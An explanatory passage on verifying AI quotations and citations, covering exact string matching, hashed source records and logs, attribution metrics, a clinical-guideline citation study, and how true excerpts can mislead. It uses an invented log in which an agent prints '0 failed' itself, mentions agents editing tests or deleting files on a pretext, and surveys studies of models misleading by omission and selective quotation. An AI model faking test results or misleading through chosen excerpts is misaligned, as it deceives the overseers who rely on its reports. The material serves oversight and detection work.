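Subramanian and colleagues report that 38.8% of the quotations by their model, B1ade-1B, were accurate (494 of 1,274), compared with 49.2% for the larger Qwen-1.5B. The score depends heavily on the length of the quotation relative to the passage, so these figures are a poor measure of how often either model copied correctly.

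Similarity scores are more useful after an exact search has failed. The program can find the most similar passage in the source and display it beside the quotation with the differences marked, so that a reader would see that the "not" was missing.

### Altered quotations in news answers

Broadcasters have checked by hand how well AI assistants quote the news. In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and asked them to use its articles where possible. Its report, *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants* (February 2025), found eight quotations that the assistants had altered or that did not appear in the cited article. The BBC divided these by the 62 responses that contained BBC quotations to get an error rate of 13%. It described the 13% as a share of quotations, and Nieman Lab repeated that description. A response can contain several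 quotations, so the actual share was probably lower.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. It covered 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Journalists judged whether each quotation matched the cited source and named the right speaker. According to the full report by the EBU and BBC, 12% of the 1,053 responses with direct quotations had significant problems with them. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. The 12% is not directly comparable to the BBC's earlier 13%, because the BBC study counted faulty quotations and this one counted responses with significant problems.

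An exact search would have caught many of these errors. Perplexity, for example, changed a statement by the family of the singer Liam Payne by moving "forever", adding "always" and replacing "funny" with "loving". The altered statement scores about 0.88 on the similarity formula, so a threshold of 0.8 would have accepted it. In an answer about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying "drastic pay reductions", although the BBC article had "savage pay cuts". Two other quotations in the same answer seem to have been entirely invented.

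Whether the program catches other errors depends on where it looks. In an answer about the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley, Perplexity quoted a police source. The words were not in the article it cited, but they were in another BBC article. A search of the cited article would not have found the quotation, while a search of the whole BBC website would have found it and missed the wrong citation.

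A program that checks only whether the quoted words appear in the source can also approve a quotation that names the wrong speaker. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The cited article contained those words but attributed them to Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economic affairs minister. To catch this error, someone has to read the text around the quotation. The program can also reject a faithful quotation because it has been translated. If an assistant answers in English from a German article, its quotation will fail the check unless the assistant also supplies the German.

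These error rates may no longer hold, since newer models may well copy more accurately. The assistants in the larger study answered in May and June 2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and that of Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by the German broadcaster that took part, says the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results.

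### What can serve as a source record

A string match is only as reliable as the text that the program searches. Web pages change, so the system should save a copy of each page it fetches, along with the address and the time. Otherwise, a later edit could make an accurate quotation fail the check or a false one pass.

The overseer can detect changes to a saved copy with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing even one character of the text changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same digest. The overseer computes the digest when saving the document and again before the check. If the two match, the text has not changed.

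Hashes also help when the overseer cannot share the source. Most of the professional codes in *TenetBench* are not free to republish, so Anichkov and colleagues published a SHA-256 digest of each clause instead of its wording, along with the publisher, address and edition. Readers with their own copy can compute the digest and check whether their text matches. Because one extra space would change the digest, the team also published its normalisation rule. A hospital could use the same approach to let an outside auditor confirm that two parties hold the same version of a confidential record.

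A digest of a whole clause shows that two texts differ, but not where. Anichkov and colleagues built on an earlier scheme that hashes each token separately. With that scheme, readers whose edition was close to the original could still match between 98.7% and 99.79% of the tokens, but a more distant edition produced many more errors.

A matching digest does not mean that the text was authentic when the overseer saved it, or that it is still current. When a user asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006. An exact quotation from that article would have passed any string match. Showing the source's date beside the quotation would at least give the reader a chance to notice that the article is old.

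The overseer also has to keep the saved text and the digest where the system under oversight cannot edit them. A system that can publish on the web could still post a page and quote it. The overseer can prevent this by fixing the list of permitted sources in advance or by accepting only pages that existed before the task began.

### Quoting logs and transcripts

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as running commands, editing files and reading web pages, and then report what they did. An overseer can ask an agent to support its report with quotations from the log of those steps. The danger of self-written evidence is much greater here, because the agent produces a large part of the log.

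Suppose that a coding agent reports that all tests pass and quotes "0 failed". An invented log shows how a simple search could go wrong:

| Entry | Time | Origin | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 14:02 | Test program | 10 failed |
| 42 | 14:05 | Test program | 0 failed |
| 43 | 14:20 | Agent | Edits the payment code |
| 44 | 14:21 | Agent | Prints "0 failed" |
| 45 | 14:22 | Test program | 3 failed |

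A search without word boundaries finds "0 failed" in entries 41, 42 and 44. Adding word boundaries removes entry 41, and searching only the test program's output removes entry 44, which the agent wrote. That leaves entry 42, which is genuine but describes the code before the last edit. The program will return "unverified" only if it also requires a test result from after that edit. A quotation from a log therefore needs an entry number, a time and an origin.

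To keep the log reliable, software that the agent cannot control should record each entry as it happens. This software can also link the entries in a hash chain. If *e*ₖ is the *k*th entry and *H* is the hash function, the digest for that entry is

*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ).

Each digest depends on the one before it, so changing or deleting an early entry changes every later digest. The overseer can detect such tampering by keeping just the latest digest somewhere the agent cannot reach.

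A hash chain protects entries after the software has recorded them, but it doesn't ensure that they were true to begin with. An agent that can edit the test program could make it print "0 failed" even when tests fail. The log would then accurately record that output, but the output would be meaningless. When the result matters, the overseer should run a separate copy of the tests that the agent has never been able to edit.

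When the source is a conversation transcript, it matters who said the quoted passage. The words "delete the backups" could be a user's instruction, an agent's own suggestion or a line from a web page the agent read. If the agent claims that the user gave the order, the program should search only the user's messages. To check a claim about what a model wrote, the program should search that model's messages. For this reason, the judge in *TenetBench* quoted the answers of the models under test.

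In a long session, the transcript can become too long for the model's input, and some software then replaces the earlier steps with a summary written by the model. A quotation from that summary would match the model's input exactly, but the model would only be quoting itself. The program therefore has to search the original entries, which the overseer needs to keep even after the agent can no longer see them.

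## Checking that the passage supports the claim

Once a program has found a quotation in the source, a person or a model still has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim.

### What counts as support

Researchers call the relation between a statement and the passages that back it "attribution". *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021)LS defines it for a system that supplies a statement *s* and a set of passages *P*. The statement is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*". A statement can pass this test and still be false, like GopherCite's answer about Red Bull.

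The reader first has to work out what the statement means in context. Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "He was 25 years old". On its own, the reply could refer to anyone, so Rashkin and colleagues apply the test to the full statement that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. A passage that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports this statement, even if the number 25 does not appear in the passage.

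Some passages support a claim only if the reader has background knowledge. For example, the running times of three films may add up to 558 minutes, but a reader must know that these films make up the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy to conclude that the trilogy is 558 minutes long. People can reasonably disagree about how much knowledge to assume.

In the study, five trained annotators judged each example in two stages, and the majority verdict counted. They first read the answer without the source, so that they couldn't use the source to make sense of unclear wording, and decided whether they could understand the answer. They then read the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the answer. An answer failed if even one detail was unsupported or if context was missing, though annotators could notice missing context only if it was in the text they were shown.

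### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of judgement in a benchmark called ALCE. The benchmark replaces the human reader with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is trained to predict whether one text follows from another. Let *φ*(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the model predicts that *s* follows from the passages *P*, and 0 if not. ALCE splits an answer into *n* statements, where the *i*th statement, *s*ᵢ, cites the set of passages *C*ᵢ.

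Citation recall measures how many statements have full support:

*R*ᵢ = 1 if *C*ᵢ is not empty and *φ*(*C*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) = 1, and *R*ᵢ = 0 otherwise

citation recall = (*R*₁ + ... + *R*ₙ) / *n*

Citation precision measures how many citations are useful. ALCE treats a citation *c* as irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations support it without *c*:

*φ*(*c*, *s*ᵢ) = 0 and *φ*(*C*ᵢ without *c*, *s*ᵢ) = 1

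A citation scores 1 if its statement has full support and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Precision is the average score over all citations in the answer.

Here is an invented answer about the trial report, where A is the report's first sentence and B is its second.

| Statement | Citations | Recall | Score of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug did not reduce relapse overall, but relapse fell in patients under 40. | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
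| Relapse fell from 30% to 18% in patients under 40. | A, B | 1 | A: 0, B: 1 |
| The drug is safe for older patients. | A | 0 | A: 0 |

Recall is 2/3 (67%) and precision is 3/5 (60%). Sentence A counts as useful for the first statement, which needs both A and B, but not for the statement about patients under 40, which needs only B.

ALCE gives no credit for partial support. If one passage supports half of a statement and another supports all of it, ALCE counts the first as irrelevant, although a person might call it partly supportive. This makes ALCE's precision scores somewhat lower than those of human raters.

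A system can also get a high citation score without being useful. When Gao and colleagues returned the top search result as the answer and cited it, the scores were almost perfect. ALCE therefore measures fluency and correctness separately. An overseer who looks only at support could favour systems that make few or trivial claims.

### How far judges agree

To measure how well two judges agree, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

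*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two judges who each answer "supported" 90% of the time, at random, will agree on 82% of cases, but their kappa will be about 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

ALCE's NLI model agreed with human raters on 85.1% of recall judgements (*κ* = 0.698) and 77.6% of precision judgements (*κ* = 0.525). If the human raters were right, the model got about one recall judgement in seven wrong. The errors mostly cancelled out in the averages. For ChatGPT's answers to one set of factual questions, recall was 74.7% according to human raters and 75.3% according to the model. An NLI model this accurate can be used to compare two systems, but an overseer should be more cautious about trusting its judgement of a single claim.

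The scores also become less reliable when a system selects answers to maximise them. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On the factual questions, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points but the human score by only 4.6. On questions that needed longer explanations, the gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points.

More recent studies often use a general-purpose language model as the judge. It can recognise partial support, take the user's question into account and explain its verdict. Expert raters are expensive in medicine, so *MedCite* (2025), a framework for medical answers with citations, also uses a model to judge support.

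### Fourteen models and four clinical guidelines

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether models can back every clinical claim with an exact quotation that fully supports it. They used four American guidelines, on heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total: one that asked for a fact, one about a particular patient and one about how to discuss the options with a patient.

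One model selected the relevant sections for each question in advance, and all fourteen models answered from those sections. The prompt specified two or three short sentences, with a short exact quotation after each claim. The evaluation then had four steps.

1. Software split the answer into sentences, and a model kept those that made a checkable clinical claim.
2. Software checked whether each claim had a quotation attached.
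3. Software searched for the quotation in the cited section, ignoring minor formatting differences and allowing ellipses.
4. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the question, the claim and its exact quotations. It decided whether they supported the claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradicted it.

The table shows the share of claims that remained at each stage for seven of the models.

| Model | Claims | With a quotation | With an exact quotation | At least partially supported | Fully supported |
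|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

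Eleven of the fourteen models attached exact quotations to at least 90% of their claims without special software to enforce the wording. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the string match. GPT-5-mini did about as well on that measure but fully supported its claims about twice as often, a difference that an overseer who ran only the string match would have missed.

The weakest models had more basic problems. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its quotations at the end of the answer, but the evaluation credited each quotation only to the nearest claim before it. Crediting each quotation to up to five earlier claims would have raised the share of the model's claims with a quotation from 49.6% to 86.3%, though a reader would still have had to work out which quotation belonged to which claim.

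The scores also varied between runs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran every model three times, and Claude Opus 5 fully supported 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2% of its claims. GPT-5-mini scored between 78.3% and 81.8%. The headline figure for Opus, 37.1%, is its lowest, but the gap between the two models was large in every run.

### Checking the AI judge

Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91.4% of the pairs (*κ* = 0.858) and the other on 88.6% (*κ* = 0.810). The researchers agreed with each other on 91.4% (*κ* = 0.853), so the judge agreed with each of them about as well as they did with each other.

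In most of the disagreements, the judge was stricter than the people. Both people agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts. Of the 30 claims it rated partially supported, one person rated 4 as fully supported and the other rated 5. This fits how the judge was instructed, which was to choose the less generous verdict when it could not decide. If it was equally strict with Claude Opus 5's 399 partially supported claims, the model's score should have been about 45% to 47% instead of 37.1%.

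An overseer can therefore trust this judge's approvals more than its rejections. But the sample is small, and 30 correct approvals out of 30 are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

Other AI judges gave different scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found full support for 73.5% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quoted claims, GPT-5-mini for 67.6% and Grok 4.3 for 53.6%. All three judges ranked the same five models at the top, in the same order, so the comparison between models is more dependable than any single percentage.

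### What the quotations left out

The judge also classified how claims went beyond their quotations. The table combines the results for all fourteen models, which produced 3,145 partially supported or unsupported claims.

| Type of shortfall | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | The claim adds a point that the quotation does not mention | 87% |
| Strength inflation | "May consider" becomes "should" | 9% |
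| Scope inflation | Advice for one group becomes advice for everyone | 4% |
| Causal upgrade | An association becomes a cause | Under 1% |

Only 2 of 7,049 quoted claims were outright contradicted by their quotations. More often, a quotation left out a detail that a clinician might need. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a patient about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation gave the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week.

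Longer claims are harder to support because they contain more points. If a claim contains *m* points and its quotations cover each one independently with probability *r*, the chance of full support is *r*ᵐ. With *r* = 0.8, the chance is 80% for one point and 41% for four. Claude Opus 5 fully supported 59% of its quoted claims under 25 words, but 28% of those with 35 words or more.

Over half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims were at least 35 words long, compared with 11% of GPT-5-mini's. If Opus had written claims as short as GPT-5-mini's and kept its own success rate at each length, it would have fully supported about 51% of them, closing only about a third of the gap between the models.

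The prompt was also partly responsible, because it asked for a short passage. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, Claude Opus 5's score rose to 54.0% and GPT-5-mini's to 88.6%. Quotations became about 27% longer on average. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell to 8.3%, because it attached exact quotations to fewer of its claims. A clearer instruction is an easy improvement for most models, but it still left 46% of Opus's claims without full support.

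### Looking for better passages

When a quotation doesn't fully support a claim, the answering model may have invented the unsupported part, or it may have read the evidence and quoted too little of it. To find out which, Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash each claim that added something its quotation didn't support, along with all the guideline sections the answering model had read. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to copy out passages that supported the whole claim, and software checked that the passages were copied exactly.

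The search raised the share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 78.3% to 92.8% for GPT-5-mini.

| Result for Claude Opus 5 | Claims |
|---|---|
| The original quotations fully supported the claim | 244 |
| The quotations left out a point, and the search found support | 316 |
| The quotations left out a point, and the search found no support | 29 |
| The claim overstated what its quotation established | 54 |
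| The quotations did not support any part of the claim | 2 |
| The claim had no exact quotation | 13 |
| Total | 658 |

Most of Opus's poorly supported claims therefore seem to have had a basis in the guidelines. But an overseer who sees only the claim and its quotation cannot tell the 316 claims with evidence elsewhere in the guidelines from the 29 without it. In both cases, the quotation is genuine and relevant but lacks one detail of the claim.

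This suggests that an overseer should ask for a better passage before rejecting a claim. In this experiment, a second search would have cut the number of Opus's claims that needed a person's attention from 414 to 98. The overseer would still need to check the new passages, because the model that found them also judged them sufficient.

The search might also find less support in ordinary use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues wrote their questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers. When the sources do not answer a question, more of the added details could be invented.

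### Other tests of citations

Yeginbergen and colleagues also scored which document models chose, and found that models often cite the right document but quote the wrong part of it. With constrained decoding, Qwen3-8B scored 65.8 out of 100 for documents and 27.2 for passages on questions from 32 specialist fields. On biomedical questions, it scored 43.4 for documents and 17.4 for passages.

GPT-5.4 nevertheless gave the quotations in this study high marks for supporting the claims. Both results can be true, because a model can make a minor claim and quote a passage that supports it while missing the passage that best answers the question. An overseer therefore can't conclude from a high support score that the model found the most important evidence.

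The models also tended to answer yes/no questions without citing anything. On biomedical yes/no questions, their citation rate was 35.6% with prompting alone and about 90% when software enforced citations. If an evaluation measures support only for claims that have quotations, a model can improve its score by omitting quotations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting every claim in their main score.

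*VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) checked the citations of four models on 500 biomedical questions. The models answered from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, and a natural language inference (NLI) model judged whether each cited sentence followed from its source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that only a minority of the cited claims did. The true rate of support may be higher, since an NLI model can miss support that a specialist would recognise.

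*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, an automated system that checks whether the web pages models cite support their medical statements. Its main result, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues summarise it, is that at least half of responses were not fully supported. In the earlier preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time when judging sources.

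SourceCheckup's result is not directly comparable with the guideline study's, because SourceCheckup counts a whole response as unsupported if any statement in it is unsupported. If a response makes ten statements and each independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the whole response has about a 60% chance. However, SourceCheckup's models could cite a whole web page, which is more likely to fully support a statement than a short quotation is. The reader then has to search the page for the relevant sentence.

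### Whether the model used the passage

A model can cite a passage that supports its answer even if it would have given the same answer without reading the passage. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer from its training and then cite a document that says Berlin. The answer and citation would look the same if the model had taken the answer from the document.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. The paper uses "post-rationalisation" for cases where the model settles on an answer first and then looks for a document to cite.

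To test for this, they gave questions from real users, along with five Wikipedia passages each, to Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added each to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. If the model cited the altered passage for that phrase, it was probably just matching words.

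The model did this in 12% of cases when the altered passage was chosen at random. The rate was 57% for passages the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

The experiment is good evidence that word matching happens, but the abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness goes too far. The 57% comes from passages that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so it doesn't show how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. A relevant passage with the answer added to it may also look like real evidence. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and that the added text might have changed how it reached its answer.

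A more direct test would be to change the fact in the source. If someone edited the trial report to say that relapse fell to 24%, and a model still answered 18% and cited the report, its answer would have come from somewhere else.

An overseer can check whether a claim has support without knowing how the model arrived at it. In the guideline study, a different model found the 316 extra passages after Claude Opus 5 had written its claims. Those passages cannot show why Opus made the claims, but a clinician could still use them to check the advice.

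The model's actual reasons matter more when an overseer wants to predict what it will do next. Suppose a hospital finds that a model's advice always matches the guideline it cites, and then replaces the guideline with a new edition. A model that reads the guideline will change its advice, while one that answers from memory may keep giving the old advice. Similarly, an agent might delete files and quote a user's message that permitted the deletion. If the agent's actual reason was to save space, it might delete other files without permission.

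## Exact quotations that mislead

The trial report's sentence about patients under 40 can mislead a doctor even when a system quotes it exactly, because people tend to assume a quoted result is the main one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the more general point that a claim can follow logically from its evidence and still mislead, because readers infer more than the evidence supports.

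### Six ways to mislead with exact words

The subgroup example in this table comes from the trial report. The other sources are invented for the purpose.

| How the quotation misleads | What the source contains | Exact quotation | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut qualifier | "The drug is safe at doses below 10 mg." | "The drug is safe" | The drug is safe at any dose |
| Unresolved pronoun | "Doctors gave up the older drug in 2019. It damaged the liver." | "It damaged the liver." | The new drug damages the liver |
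| Rejected view | "The drug prevents every relapse. So its maker claimed, and the trial proved it wrong." | "The drug prevents every relapse." | The source endorses this view |
| Subgroup presented as the whole | The two-sentence trial report | "In patients under 40, relapse fell from 30% to 18%." | The drug lowers relapse in general |
| Superseded passage | A 2021 guideline, which a 2025 edition with a lower dose has replaced | "Take 20 mg a day." | 20 mg is the current advice |
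| Unrepresentative choice | A review of 20 trials, 19 of which found no benefit | "The Leeds trial found a clear benefit." | Trials generally find a benefit |

The cases differ in where a reader would find the correction. The missing qualifier is in the same sentence as the quotation. An adjacent sentence shows what the pronoun refers to and that the quoted view is rejected. The trial's overall result is also in an adjacent sentence here, but in a full-length paper it could be ten pages away. The 2021 guideline contains no sign that the dose has changed. For the review, a single sentence may not be enough, because the reader needs to know what the other 19 trials found.

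*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives an example of an unrepresentative choice. A conservative German newspaper covered a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. It accurately reported that half of the respondents found ARD's programmes balanced and 22% found them left-leaning, but left out the 19% who found them conservative.

Paltering is misleading someone with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies the term to language models and limits it to intentional omissions, but a model can also choose a misleading excerpt by accident. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) divides model deception into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion (misleading through framing or emphasis). A string match rules out fabricated wording but does not detect omission or pragmatic distortion.

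### Summaries made entirely of copied text

Extractive summarization programs build a summary by copying sentences, or parts of sentences, from an article. Researchers often assumed that such summaries were faithful because they contain no new wording. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, tested this on 1,600 summaries, made by running 16 programs on 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Two annotators compared each summary with its article and then discussed where they disagreed.

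| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "that" or "she" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or a fragment attaches to the wrong statement | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A word such as "but" has nothing to connect to | 10.7% |
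| Other misleading information | The selection is biased or gives a wrong impression | 4.9% |
| At least one of these | | 30.3% |

One of the articles reported that most people who try to climb Mount Everest fail, that climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash, and "that's why" an Indian army team planned to collect some of it. One program copied the sentences about failed climbs and the army but not the one about trash, so in its summary the army seems to be cleaning the mountain because climbers don't reach the top. Another program placed the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", as if they had died while cleaning rather than while trying to reach the summit.

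The 30.3% overstates how often a reader would form a false belief. Most of the problems were pronouns and linking words that referred to text missing from the summary, which are more likely to confuse readers than to deceive them. Incorrect coreference, incorrect discourse and other misleading information affected at most 10% of the summaries. But nobody had told these programs to mislead, so their errors show the effects of careless selection rather than what a system could do if it tried to mislead.

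The program with the fewest problems copied the first three sentences of each article, which keeps them in their original context. The two with the most problems chose whatever text best matched a summary written by a person. All the programs date from 2022 or earlier, and a current model would probably avoid many of the dangling pronouns.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, found far fewer errors when GPT-4 answered questions with word-for-word quotations. Only 3 of the 1,383 citations they examined failed to support their sentence, and in all three GPT-4 had taken the quotation out of context. For example, when asked about the right to property in India, it quoted "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from a web page where this was one of the statements in a multiple-choice question rather than an assertion of fact.

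This study used a much more lenient standard. A citation passed if its source supported at least one claim in the sentence, so a genuine subgroup result would have passed even if it gave the wrong impression of the trial. GPT-4 also chose from snippets of about 1,000 characters, so it may have missed a qualification elsewhere on the page. The study suggests that GPT-4 seldom attached irrelevant quotations to its answers, but it does not establish how often the quotations misled.

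### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a source contains *n* passages and that each has a probability *p* of seeming to support a claim. If the passages are independent, the probability that at least one seems supportive is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each passage has a 1% chance of appearing to support a false claim (*p* = 1%) and the source has 200 passages (*n* = 200), the chance that at least one appears to support it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. A system that can search the whole source will therefore usually find an exact quotation that appears to support the claim.

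Suppose 20% of the passages seem to support a claim when it is true, and 1% when it is false. If software draws one passage at random, it is 20 times as likely to find a supportive one for a true claim as for a false one. But an advocate, a system arguing for the claim, can search all 200 passages. It is almost certain to find a supportive one if the claim is true, and has an 87% chance if the claim is false. A supportive quotation from an advocate is therefore only about 1.15 times (1 / 0.87) as likely for a true claim as for a false one.

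An overseer who started out at 50% should therefore move to 95% after seeing the random passage but only to 54% after seeing the advocate's, even if the two passages are word for word the same. The advantage shrinks as the source gets longer:

| Passages the advocate can search | Chance of finding support for a false claim | Odds in favour of truth | Overseer's belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
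| 1 | 1% | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.3 to 1 | 90% |
| 50 | 39% | 2.5 to 1 | 72% |
| 200 | 87% | 1.15 to 1 | 54% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that passages are independent. Passages in one document often repeat the same facts, so 200 passages might behave more like 20 independent ones. The chance of finding support for a false claim would then be 18%, and the advocate's quotation would favour truth by about 5 to 1. But an advocate allowed to cut sentences into fragments has more passages to search, and fragments are more likely than whole sentences to seem supportive.

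Asking for several quotations helps. With the original numbers, a false claim has on average two passages that seem to support it, and a true claim has 40. The chance that a false claim has at least five such passages is about 5%, so five quotations give the overseer almost as much evidence as a single random passage would. This works only if the five are independent. An advocate could otherwise quote the same subgroup result from the abstract, results, discussion, conclusion and a press release.

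### Models that mislead with true statements

A system arguing for a claim has a reason to select passages this way, and so does a consultant assigned to argue for the wrong answer. Whether language models do so seems to depend on the task. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave models six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary. The instructions were either neutral or had the model work for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to buy a financial product. The experiment covered 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations.

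The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. *JANUS* measures the share of favourable facts in the summary minus the share of adverse facts. Dropping one adverse fact would raise the score by 0.33, but the largest average increase for any model was 0.03. The goal did tend to make models move favourable facts ahead of adverse ones, and they softened the costs with wording such as "just $8,900".

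An exact-quotation rule would prevent a model from adding "just" inside the quotation marks, but the model could still add it outside them or put the favourable quotations first. The finding about omission is only partly reassuring, because six short facts fit easily into a summary and the models had no need to leave any out. A model answering from a 10,000-word document must omit nearly all of it.

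True statements can also mislead other models. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models read series of truthful posts about real news events, arranged to suggest rumours that no single post established. Most of the models accepted most of the rumours, often with high confidence. In one case, the posts mentioned 13 people and, separately, hostages in a café, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Majority voting and review by another model left many of the errors in place, because every reviewer saw the same selection of posts.

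Hu and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks whether any individual post directly supports the claim and warns the model if none does. It raised the accuracy of the models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. An overseer could apply the same rule to quotations by requiring a single passage to support the whole claim. The rule would catch the 13 hostages example, but it would also flag sound conclusions that combine two passages, and it would miss the subgroup quotation.

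### Detecting misleading excerpts

Misleading excerpts are much harder for software to detect than altered ones. Song, Song and colleagues (2023) studied "contextomy", quoting words out of context in a way that changes the speaker's meaning, in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*. In one Korean article, a financial expert warned that the country might end up like Greece if it did not protect its fiscal health. The headline dropped the condition and "quoted" the expert as saying that a debt crisis like Greece's was on the horizon.

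Their detector compared the headline quotation with the most similar quotation in the article and reached an *F*1 score of 0.77 on 1,600 labelled articles. The team had excluded articles whose body contained the headline quotation word for word, reasoning that a string match could handle those. But an identical quotation can still be out of context, so the study did not test the excerpts that matter most for verified quotation.

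Zhang, Wan and Bansal tested a program on copied text. It looked for pronouns that referred to one thing in the article and another in the summary. It flagged 32 summaries, 28 of them correctly, but missed more than half of all such cases. To detect other misleading information, the program compared the emotional tone of the summary with that of the article. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with the annotators' judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

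Recent language models do better when they have the whole source. In *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), one model splits the source into single facts and rates each one's importance from 1 to 3. A second model then scores how far the answer omits, distorts, evades or obscures each fact, and software combines the scores into a weighted average. *DECOR* evaluates this method using AUROC, the probability that a deceptive answer gets a higher score than an honest one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

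*DECOR* scored 0.935 on 600 answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in scenarios with some pressure to deceive, such as selling a risky investment. Asking the same judge model whether an answer was deceptive scored 0.899. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor raised *DECOR*'s score to 0.974. On 47 longer conversations, however, *DECOR* scored only 0.654. The answers also included fabricated and distorted facts, and removing the check for these hurt the results most, so scores could be lower for answers that mislead only by omission.

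An auditor that sees only the claim and the quotation has much less information. *RCMN* (2026) reports that models could often predict how readers would interpret a misleading message without seeing the full evidence, but were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when it left something out. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave eight models sentences from scientific papers along with the passages they cited, and asked them to mark each citation correct or choose among nine kinds of error. The models did worst on errors that require an understanding of the passage, such as turning a finding about Twitter into one about all social media. Extra reasoning raised their average score for naming the error by 13.0 points, but their score for telling correct citations from incorrect ones by only 1.4.

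### Showing the surrounding text

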